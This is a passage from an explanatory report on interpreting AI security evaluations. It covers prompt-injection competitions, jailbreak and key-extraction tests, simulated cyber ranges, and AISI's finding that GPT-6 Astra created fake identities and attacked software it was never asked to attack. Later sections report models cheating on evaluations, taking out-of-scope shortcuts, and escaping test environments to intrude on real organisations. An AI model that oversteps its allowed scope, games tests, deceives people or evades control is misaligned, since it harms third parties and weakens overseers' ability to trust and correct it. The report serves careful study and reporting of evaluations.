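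Identical runs also gave different results. In a larger comparison of 24 combinations of model and agent software, a single run found, on average, between 68% and 91% of the flaws that the same combination found in two runs combined, depending on the combination. GPT-5.5's gain of 2% is well within this variation, so it would be wrong to report it as an improvement.

In coding tools, the user's settings can matter more than any choice the evaluator makes. In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran one model, GLM-5.2, inside six coding tools and planted malicious material in its tasks. Attacks succeeded 29.2% of the time when the tools asked the user before taking sensitive actions, and 95.6% of the time when the researchers switched on automatic approval. In a separate comparison, cutting off network access reduced the attack success rate from 57.1% to 0.8%, but it also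 lowered the agents' completion rate on legitimate tasks by 24.5 percentage points.

The tools included Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, but the test used neither company's models. A headline such as "Claude Code falls for hidden instructions" would lead most readers to blame Claude, even though the model was Z.ai's GLM-5.2. A report on an agent has to name the tool and the model separately.

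### Attacks made for the model

CAISI showed in January 2025 how much a score can depend on the attacks used. It tested the upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024, so the figures are out of date, but the test design is still useful. The model was among the best at resisting the hijacking attacks in AgentDojo, the test framework CAISI used. The strongest of those attacks succeeded 11% of the time.

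CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks specifically for this model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of tasks from a simulated office and tested them on office tasks they had set aside. The strongest attack succeeded 81% of the time. Because the test tasks were new, this success was not just the result of tailoring the wording to particular examples. The attacks also worked in simulated travel, banking and messaging environments that the attackers had not used during development.

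The 11% was correct for the older attacks. Writing that the model resisted 89% of hijacking attempts would have been a mistake, because real attackers would look for its particular weaknesses, as CAISI did.

A large group of attackers can search more widely than one team. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed Gray Swan's competition to hijack 13 models. Its 41 scenarios covered agents that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. In most of them, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. Of 271,588 attempts, 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

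The same records can yield much higher success rates. Participants could try an attack privately before submitting it for judging, and the published rates count all these tries. Counting only the 67,634 submissions would raise the overall rate from 3.2% to 12.8%. If attacks that the agent revealed to the user also counted, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate would be about 16%. Only 0.5% of attempts on Opus 4.5 worked, but participants succeeded against it at least once in 13 (35%) of the 37 scenarios included in the final results.

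Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for attacks of this kind, because participants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action to trigger. Real attackers would usually know less. But the rates average all attempts, including beginners' experiments. When the researchers took attacks that had already worked on a Claude or GPT model and replayed them against the same model, at least half succeeded again, so 0.5% is far too low an estimate for an attacker who has a proven attack.

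The replays also changed the ranking. Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks and ran them again on every model that could accept them. Opus 4.5 was still the hardest to hijack, with an attack success rate of 2.5%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro (45%) was no longer the easiest, since Qwen3 VL (53%) and Amazon's Nova Premier (51%) had higher rates.

These rates depend on which models the attacks had first worked on. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models, whereas none of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL succeeded on Opus. Most attacks in the set had first worked on weaker models, so success rates would probably have been higher for every model if more of the attacks had come from tests on strong models.

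With its main conditions, the finding for Opus 4.5 could read:

Participants in a public competition made about 12,000 attempts to hijack agents running Claude Opus 4.5, with extended reasoning off. About 0.5% succeeded, and 13 of the 37 scenarios had at least one success. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent also hid the harmful action from the user. Participants knew more about each task than most real attackers would. An attacker who reuses a proven attack may succeed far more often.

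The report should also give the date of its figures. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, Gray Swan held the competition six times from late 2025 to August 2026, so figures from the first round describe older models and attacks.

### How far a result extends

These experiments suggest that a finding applies only to the models and configurations tested, and that extending it further requires separate support. Evertz and colleagues found that 34 of the 72 papers they reviewed (47.2%) extended at least some of their findings to models the researchers had not tested. In 53 papers (73.6%), readers could not tell exactly which version of a model the researchers had used, and none of those papers mentioned the problem.

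Evertz and colleagues tested whether the version matters by giving models a secret key, telling them not to reveal it, and making 1,000 attempts to extract it from each. One snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed the key in 4.6% of attempts and the next in 16.1%, so a report that named only "GPT-3.5 Turbo" could have given either figure.

Downloaded models varied even more. Evertz and colleagues tested copies of CodeLlama 7b from two sources. At full precision, the attacks succeeded at similar rates on both copies, 18.2% and 19.4%. When both were compressed to 4 bits per weight, the rates were 15.5% and 58.2%. The researchers suggest that heavily compressed models tend to be more vulnerable, but their results are mixed. One copy of Llama 2 leaked the key less often at 2 bits (1.6%) than at full precision (6.1%). An evaluator therefore can't use a general rule to correct for compression and has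 to test the copy that people will use.

Extending a result to a model's successor is just as risky. In the competition replays, attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro. Concluding from the original competition that Google's models are the easiest to hijack would already have been wrong for the newer model.

Under this rule, evaluators can still make predictions about models and configurations they haven't tested, provided they label the predictions and give reasons. This answers the objection that the rule makes evaluations almost useless because developers replace models every few months and nobody can test every configuration. For example, all three Claude 4.5 models in the competition had success rates between 0.5% and 1.3%, so it would be reasonable to predict a similar rate for a fourth that shared their training, as long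 as the prediction stayed out of the table of results.

### Conclusions that survive a change of harness

A confirmed success is usually firmer evidence than a failure. If a researcher gets a model to give dangerous help and an expert checks the answer, the model did so at least once, whatever another judge or harness would have found. Chouldechova and colleagues exclude such existence proofs from their criticism because these proofs don't measure how often something happens. The expert's check is essential because keyword matching would have counted Vicuna's translated requests as successful jailbreaks. Even a real success may be hard to repeat, so the report should say how many times the researcher tried.

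The same asymmetry applies to tests of skill. GPT-5.4's score of 81.4% on SecEval shows that it could answer most of the questions, unless it cheated or had seen them in training. Its score of 0.3% didn't show that it couldn't, because a faulty harness or a poor prompt can also produce a low score. Before reporting that a model lacks a dangerous skill, an evaluator should look at the raw answers and try to improve the setup.

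Models can keep the same ranking even when their scores change. In the judge study, Vicuna was the easiest of the three models to jailbreak and Llama 2 the hardest under all three procedures, even though Vicuna's rate ranged from 28% to 87%. Claude Opus 4.5 was the hardest model to hijack in both the competition and the replays. In the vulnerability study, GPT-5.5 found more flaws than Composer-2.5 with the short prompt (80 against 72.5) and fewer with the detailed one (86.5 against 91.5), but both found more than GLM-5.1 and Gemma with either prompt. A report can therefore say that GPT-5.5 and Composer-2.5 found more flaws than the other two models, but not that either of them did better than the other overall.

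CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* is a good example of restraint. CAISI, which had helped with the analysis, led its summary with the findings least likely to depend on the setup: participants had hijacked every model at least once, and the models differed sharply. It left out the table ranking the models, so a buyer choosing between two of them can't use the summary to compare them. Publishing the rates with their conditions would serve that buyer better, as long as the publisher also states which differences hold up under other reasonable setups.

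An evaluator can often check how much scores depend on the test harness without running the model again. If she has saved the model's answers, she can score them again with a second judge or count unreadable answers differently. Changing the prompt, the tools or the attacks requires new answers, so she may have the resources to test only one or two alternatives. She should choose the ones most likely to overturn her main conclusion, and publish the results even if they do.

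### Settings to report

Readers can judge how far a score extends only if they know what produced it. A report on a named model should state at least the following:

| Part of the setup | What to state |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, provider and test dates; for downloaded weights, the source and the level of compression |
| Answer generation | System prompt, randomness, reasoning level, length limit and any rule that stops an answer early |
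| Agent software | Name and version, tools, added context, and which actions need the user's approval |
| Safeguards | Which were active, and who ran them |
| Attacks | Where they came from, their age, whether anyone adapted them to this model, and what the attacker knew |
| Tries | Number per request, the rule for stopping, and whether the rate counts attempts, requests or scenarios |
| Judge | Version, instructions, pass mark, which answers it saw, and its error rates for each model |
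| Unreadable answers | How many there were, and whether they counted as failures |
| Repetition | Number of complete runs, and how much the results varied |

A written description may still not be enough to repeat a test. Berriche and colleagues looked for nine settings in the documentation of each of eight benchmarks and could not reproduce 44 of the 72 from the documentation alone. One paper specified random sampling, but the released program always chose the most likely next word. That discrepancy changed one model's score by 40 percentage points. Evaluators can avoid such contradictions by publishing the configuration file that the test used, with any dangerous prompts removed.

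## Simulated network attacks and real networks

An attack on a company's network can take dozens of steps, most of which depend on earlier ones. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests whether a model can carry out such an attack on its own. It runs these tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built for attack exercises. Since April 2026, AISI has reported how several commercial models did on a range called The Last Ones. Some headlines used these results to make claims about real companies' networks. Those networks differ from the range in ways that make some attacks harder and others easier.

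### The Last Ones

The range simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four subnets. The attacking model starts with a connection to the network but, according to The Decoder, no login credentials. It has to explore the network, find vulnerabilities, steal credentials, move from machine to machine and copy data out of a protected database. AISI's experts laid out a route of 32 steps in advance. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that the steps form nine milestones and that the model works in a simple loop of reasoning and acting, using Kali Linux, an operating system with security-testing tools.

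In AISI's standard test, each attempt is limited to 100 million tokens. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. The 20-hour figure describes the task's difficulty, not how long the model took.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to complete the range. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 6 of 10 for a newer version of Mythos Preview and 3 of 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI had first reported 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5 and did not explain the change. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the earlier figure. In July, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 completed the range in 1 of 10 attempts.

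### What ten attempts can show

With only ten attempts, a model's true success rate could be far from the published one. For three successes in ten, these two conditions set the limits of the exact 95% interval:

**P(3 or more successes in 10) = 2.5% if the true rate is 6.7%**

**P(3 or fewer successes in 10) = 2.5% if the true rate is 65.2%**

The same calculation for each model gives:

| Model | Date of report | Completed attacks | Exact 95% interval |
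|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |

The newer Mythos version succeeded twice as often as the first. But if both had the same true success rate, a gap at least this large would occur about 37% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing small counts. AISI would need 40 to 50 attempts with each version to have a good chance of telling a true rate of 30% from one of 60%. The newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which is further evidence of improvement because the first version had never completed it.

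GPT-5.5 and the first Mythos version both scored 3 of 10, but this doesn't show that they are equally capable, since one could have a true success rate of 15% and the other 50%. Kimi K3's score of 1 of 10 is also too close to GPT-5.5's to rank the two models.

Kimi K3 appears weaker than the best US models. It completed the range in 1 of 10 attempts, while the two most reliable US models had completed it in 6 and 7 of 10 by July. If two models were equally reliable, a gap as large as 7 to 1 would occur by chance only about 2% of the time, and one as large as 6 to 1 about 6% of the time. The intervals for 7 and 1 successes (35% to 93% and 0.3% to 45%) overlap, but this does not prove that the two models perform equally well. The evidence for a gap is a little weaker than the 2% and 6% figures suggest, because they compare Kimi K3 with the best performers from a larger group.

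The average number of steps is more informative because it includes failed attempts. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. Its one complete attack raised that average, and its other nine attempts averaged about step 15.

More attempts at The Last Ones would narrow these intervals, but the intervals would still describe only that network. To learn how often a model could take over small company networks in general, AISI would have to test it on many different ones.

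### The assessment of Kimi K3

The result for Kimi K3 comes from the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July, a week after the model's launch and a few days before Moonshot AI planned to release the weights. UK AISI and CAISI concluded from the one complete attack that Kimi K3 can autonomously attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems, when directed to do so" and given initial access to the network.

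Each part of that sentence rules out a common misreading: that the claim applies to a bank with a security team, that the model attacks companies on its own initiative, or that it breaks in from outside. One success is enough to support "can" if the model didn't cheat, but not "usually can".

UK AISI and CAISI then list how the range differs from real networks: it has no active defenders or defensive tools, the model is not penalized for actions that would set off security alerts, and the designers built in a path for the attack. The list comes directly after the conclusion, so a journalist who copies the conclusion will probably see it.

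The institutes also state clearly that they tested the closed US models with system-level safeguards disabled, unlike the public versions, so the 28.5 steps do not describe what an ordinary customer could get from those products. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, but this is not evidence that US safeguards work better, because the US models' system-level safeguards were off.

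The institutes also warn that their overall cyber score for Kimi K3 is less certain than the other models' scores because it is based on a single benchmark, ExploitBench. ExploitBench tests whether models can develop working exploits for 41 known flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never got as far as running code of its choice on the target, while the best models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

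The assessment could still be better. The institutes do not name the "most cyber-capable" US models in the text, so readers cannot look up their earlier results. They give confidence intervals for ExploitBench but none for the range. The summary at the top of the page gives the average number of steps and says that Kimi K3 performed "significantly below" the leading models, but it leaves out the complete attack. For a company that has to defend its network, the complete attack is probably the more important finding, since anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without Moonshot AI's permission. One more sentence in the summary would have been enough:

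> We gave Kimi K3 access to a small network without active defenders, and it completed a simulated attack on the network in one of ten attempts.

### Unrequested attacks by GPT-6 Astra

The Last Ones tests whether a model can carry out an attack when told to. In September 2026, AISI investigated whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would attack targets nobody had asked it to attack. AISI did this because AI systems had recently attacked real, out-of-bounds targets during security tests.

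AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (28 September 2026) describes tests run with Petri, a tool in which language models simulate the whole scenario. AISI gave Astra a security exercise to solve, and other models made up the results of its actions. AISI tested Astra before its public release, with the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks switched off.

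In some runs, Astra created fake identities, deceived simulated developers and planted malicious code in their open-source software. This is a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker reaches victims through software they trust. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none.

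Help Net Security doesn't give the number of runs. If Astra and Sol had the same number, each had at least 48, because no smaller number produces both percentages. With 48 runs each, the counts would be 14 and 3, and Astra's interval would run from about 17% to 44%. If the runs were independent, a gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so the difference is probably real within this simulation.

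Even so, 29.2% is not the chance that Astra would succeed in the real world, and the figure is better evidence of what Astra will try than of what it can do. A language model decided whether the simulated developers believed the fake identities, and real developers might be more or less suspicious. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* mentions that creating a fake identity often requires having an email address and solving a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots.

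The evidence for even that is uncertain, because Astra may have noticed that it was in a simulation and changed its behavior. AISI called this the main limitation and concluded only that it was "possible" that the model could attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

The press coverage was less careful, mostly in the headlines. Help Net Security explained the simulation in its second paragraph but left it out of the headline. The headline's phrase "despite being told not to" also doesn't fit the 29.2% rate well, because that rate apparently comes from runs with the original instructions. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope, Astra still completed attacks "occasionally", but the article gives no rate for those runs. A reader who combines the headline with the percentage will think Astra disobeyed an explicit limit in almost three runs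 out of ten.

Punto Informatico's headline says that Astra "can" carry out supply-chain attacks, and the article treats the test as confirmation of the model's cyber skills. It also links the result to OpenAI's decision to suspend the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, a different model that AISI did not test in this evaluation. Socket, which sells protection for open-source software, published *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. That headline mentions a test but not that the maintainers were simulated. The summary of another Socket article, Gooding's *New AISI Report Details How GPT-6 Astra Turned CTF Challenges* (2026), describes the projects as simulated.

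A short account that keeps the main conditions could read:

> AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, with its cyber classifiers off, in security exercises simulated by language models. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a simulated attack on open-source software that nobody had asked it to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs. Astra may have recognised the simulation, so its rate in real use could be higher or lower.

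The comparison with Sol needs particular care because OpenAI reports the opposite order. In its own evaluations, Astra was less likely overall than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Socket describes a simulation of 54,218 tasks in which Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol received 73. Both findings can be right, because a model may behave better across a wide range of tasks and worse in the few situations AISI deliberately chose, which resemble past incidents. Neither result supports a general claim that one model is more obedient than the other.

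### Do simulations exaggerate the danger?

Simulated attacks may overstate what a model could do on a real network, partly because the simulation has no defenders. An attacker who scans every machine or tries stolen passwords on a real network may set off an alarm within minutes, but no one responds when a model does this in The Last Ones. The simulation is also built with a path to the goal, which a well-maintained network may not have. The model starts inside the network with its safeguards off, while a criminal using a commercial model would first have to break in and get around the safeguards.

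A simple formula shows how much this leaves out:

**P(successful attack) = P(access) × P(takeover, given access) × P(nobody stops it, given the rest)**

Suppose that an attacker gets into 5% of the companies she targets, that her model could take over 60% of those networks if nobody intervened, and that defenders stop half of these attacks. Her overall success rate is 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.5%. The Last Ones estimates only the second of these rates, and only for one network. In this example, someone who reported the 60% as the danger to a typical company she targets would overstate it by a factor of 40.

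Success in a simulated network does not mean that a model can break into any real product. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives some support to this argument. The security firm, working with OpenAI, gave the model current off-the-shelf software and hardware to attack, with no planted flaws. Astra did much better than the earlier model on easy, medium and hard challenges, but neither solved any in the top category, "Elite".

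On the other hand, the tests may hold the models back. AISI's agent software is simple, and Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens. A criminal could use more tokens or better software, or step in when the model gets stuck. AISI's tests of narrower tasks have a lower limit of 2.5 million tokens, which AISI says "understates what frontier models can do" but keeps results comparable over time. When AISI explains a result from these narrower tests in full, it states the limit and adds that the estimate holds for other tasks only "so long as they are similar to those in our narrow cyber suite".

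A failure can also mislead when it happens in a part of the test that doesn't measure the skill in question. The first Mythos version failed to complete Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on operational technology, the systems that control industrial equipment. AISI warned that this did not show the model was bad at such attacks, because it got stuck in the simulation's ordinary office IT section. About a month later, the newer version completed the whole simulation.

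An attacker can also attack many targets. In the invented example, a 1.5% success rate is reassuring for any single company, but an attacker who tries 1,000 companies can expect to take over 15. Kimi K3's result is too imprecise for this calculation to be of much use. Across ten networks like The Last Ones, the chance of at least one takeover would be about 2% at the bottom of the result's interval and over 99% at the top.

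There is some evidence that the skills carry over to real systems. In a two-week exercise, AISI staff used several models to look for misconfigurations in a staging copy of AISI's research platform, and they found and fixed several real problems. But people directed the search, and the exercise didn't test whether a model could exploit what it found undetected.

The two arguments are compatible because a model's success in a simulated attack can overstate the risk to a well-defended company and still understate what a patient attacker could do to many badly defended ones. The largest unknown is how often defenders would notice the attack in time, which The Last Ones cannot measure.

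### Zero Energy, a harder range

AISI addressed some of these objections in Zero Energy, a range it built over five months with the security company SpecterOps. AISI published the first results on 1 December 2026. The range simulates the network of a company that does sensitive research. The machines have automated protection, and the network has no deliberately planted attack path. The model has to recover the scrambled password of an administrator account in the research department's part of the network.

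AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The exact interval for 12 of 12 is 74% to 100%, so the result is far more certain than any on The Last Ones, but it covers only one network. The newest models succeeded despite the automated protection and the lack of a planted path.

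The missing security team remains a serious limitation. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that no people or AI systems responded to the attacks, and that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, long enough for an alert team to intervene. AISI had also turned off a Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation. Unlike most companies' networks, the simulated one had no cloud services, real users or old, forgotten systems. Some of these differences helped the models, but the lack of old systems probably made their work harder.

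Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a configuration error also gave the models access to internal systems from the start. AISI disclosed the error and plans to test separate starting positions inside and outside the network. Until it does, writers should not cite the result as evidence that the models can break into a hardened network from the internet.

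Engadget's "five hours" is the time of the fastest run, about a third of the median. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* claims the tests show that the two Astra models are far better than Claude Mythos Preview at finding attack paths. That may be true, but the results it cites come from different tests, The Last Ones for Mythos and Zero Energy for Astra. OpenAI pointed out that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version has stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

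AISI left the advice to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency. In a separate post, its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, wrote that the test did not prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. He based this partly on the security practices the NCSC commonly finds in real organisations, evidence that no cyber range can provide.

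## Cheating models and misconfigured tests

AISI disclosed the configuration error in Zero Energy together with the results, so readers could allow for it. Other faults are harder to notice. A model may find the answer to a task without solving it, or evaluators may discover months later that a supposedly isolated test network was connected to the internet. The score then does not measure what the evaluator meant to test. Readers need to know which results the fault affects and what they can still conclude from them.

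### Answers from outside the test

CAISI searched the records of its past evaluations for cheating, using language models to read them and people to confirm the successful cases. In November 2025 it reported its findings on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges from past competitions. In three cases, OpenAI's GPT-5 had solved a challenge by finding the answer or a walkthrough online. The older o3 had done so once. CAISI found no such case for the other models, which included Anthropic's Opus 4 and DeepSeek's R1.

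Models also got credit without looking anything up. On CVE-Bench, a model has to exploit one particular known flaw to cause a certain effect on a server. Several models caused the effect without using the flaw, and the scoring program passed them because it checked only the effect.

CAISI's evidence supports the statement that GPT-5 got credit for at least three solutions it had not worked out itself. "GPT-5 cheats in hacking tests" would be a poor summary of that evidence. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the instructions for Cybench had not told the models that they couldn't look up answers. The number of attempts also differed between models, and the search for such cases may have missed some.

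CAISI also learned that it had been running SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. The benchmark's documentation did not clearly specify a setting, so CAISI discovered the difference by reading transcripts the others had published. CAISI now runs coding tests offline. In cyber tests, it allows models only to install software and visit approved sites.

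The UK institute looked for attempts as well as successes. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, cheating means taking a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* reports that AISI ran five models 475 times each. All five cheated in some runs, at rates that The Decoder gives:

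| Model | Runs with a cheating attempt |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

If the runs were independent, chance could easily explain the gap between GPT-5.4 and Sol, but it would be an unlikely explanation for the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview. AISI treats the rates as lower bounds because the automated monitor that flagged the attempts may have missed some. The rates do not mean that 14.1% of GPT-5.4's published successes are false. AISI says that it checks the transcripts behind its published capability results by hand and that, as far as it knows, no undetected cheating has inflated them.

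The phrase "fail to admit it" in Help Net Security's headline suggests dishonesty. When AISI asked the models about their cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time, but AISI thinks some may have misunderstood the rules. The article itself makes the opposite mistake. It reports that AISI "doesn't think models are trying to deceive anyone", but AISI wrote only that its use of the word "cheating" does not necessarily imply an intent to deceive. An evaluator can avoid both misreadings by describing the act: "In 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.4 tried a shortcut that the task did not allow."

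### How cheating changes a score

Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks. It solves 40 as intended, copies the answers to 10 from the internet and fails the other 50. The evaluator can treat the 10 copied answers in three ways:

| Copied answers | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count as successes | 50 / 100 | 50% |
| Count as failures | 40 / 100 | 40% |
| Left out | 40 / 90 | 44% |

The model might have solved some of the 10 tasks without the internet. If the evaluator caught every case of copying, its score without the internet would have been between 40% and 50%.

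The middle figure assumes that the model would have done as well on those 10 tasks as on the other 90. It may be too high, because models may cheat more when they are stuck. If the 10 were all hard tasks, and the model solved only 5 of the other 40 hard ones, it would probably have solved about one of the 10, for a score of roughly 41%. CAISI suggests discarding cheating attempts where they are rare and automatically counting them as failures where they are common. The only way to find out how the model would have done on the 10 tasks without cheating is to close the loophole and run them again.

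### METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) had to make this choice for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out, this is not how long the model itself can keep running. METR published an estimate for each treatment of the cheating:

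| Cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The estimates differ so much because a time horizon comes from a fitted curve. In simplified form, the chance that a model completes a task that takes a person *t* hours is

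**P(success) = σ(β × log₂(h / t))**

Here *h* is the time horizon, β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the same S-shaped function that CAISI used for DeepSeek V4. Suppose a model completes 70% of four-hour tasks and 40% of 16-hour tasks. The curve crosses 50% at about 10 hours. Now suppose the model also cheated in 20% of its runs on the 16-hour tasks, and the evaluator counts these as successes. Its success rate on those tasks rises to 60%, and the curve crosses 50% at about 57 hours, far beyond any task in the test. Scoring a few long tasks differently can therefore multiply the estimated time horizon.

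Excluding the runs did not help METR either, because it removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

If METR had published only the first figure, Sol would have appeared roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The third figure alone would have looked like an enormous leap. With all three, readers can see that the result depends largely on the scoring rule, and they can choose the rule that suits their purpose. A company that wants to give Sol work under strict rules has reason to count cheating as failure, while someone estimating the most the model can do also needs the higher figures.

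The disadvantage of giving several figures is that people can quote whichever one suits them, so METR's statement that none of them is robust has to appear wherever any of the figures appears.

METR still judged that Sol's software and research skills were not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI. This conclusion therefore relies on evidence from the model's developer, which also had the right to review and approve the report's text. METR disclosed both facts and said the review had not changed its conclusions.

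News coverage also widened the finding about cheating itself. METR wrote that Sol's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model it had tested with one particular type of agent software, and that prompts and task wording can influence such rates. In The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the full headline says it cheats "more than any model before it". In AISI's cyber tests, the older GPT-5.4 had a slightly higher rate than Sol. A short account of METR's result could read:

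METR could not reliably estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon because the model often cheated on its software tasks. The estimate is about 11 hours if METR counts the cheating runs as failures, 71 hours if it excludes them, and over 270 hours if it counts them as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust.

### Isolated tests that could reach the internet

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) covers 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. All six took place in test environments built by Irregular, the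 security firm that later tested GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic had wrongly told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access.

Anthropic began its search on 23 July and had found the three incidents by the next day. On 27 July it notified Irregular and the three organisations, though at first it could reach only two of the organisations, neither of which had noticed the intrusion. OpenAI (2026) says that Irregular told it on 29 July about a similar incident with OpenAI's models. Meta confirmed another the following week, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*.

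In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular attributes all the public disclosures to one underlying issue, which "originated from a single evaluation scenario", and says they are not materially separate incidents. Irregular had given a fictional target company a name that matched a real web domain, and some models attacked the real site. But Anthropic wrote that each of its three incidents involved a different scenario, and only one of them involved the matching name, so Irregular's explanation does not account for the other two.

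In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objects that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". He is right, because even if one repair fixes the shared cause, each organisation that a model broke into needs its own notice and investigation.

AISI had an incident of its own that July, though it had deliberately allowed internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* is much more specific than Irregular's post:

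| Report | Affected runs | Models | Who was notified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 of 141,006 reviewed | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model | Irregular and three organisations |
| OpenAI, on Irregular's tests | Not given | Not named | Affected third parties |
| Irregular | "Fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations" | Not named | Affected parties |
| AISI | 10 of 122 | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | GitHub, users the agents had contacted and other affected parties |

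Anthropic's six runs were out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Readers can't tell from this how often Claude attacks real systems when it can, because Anthropic did not say how many of the runs had a working connection. AISI did report the number of runs for each model, and Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of 43 runs and Sol in 1 of 35. But these rates describe one unusual task, in which faulty instructions sometimes led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without leaving the permitted scope.

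### The faulty environment and the model's conduct

The models could reach outside parties only because Irregular's environments were not isolated as intended, so that access reflects a flaw in the test. Judging the models themselves requires separate evidence of how each one behaved when it saw signs that its targets were real.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", largely because the models wrote in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that judgment on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

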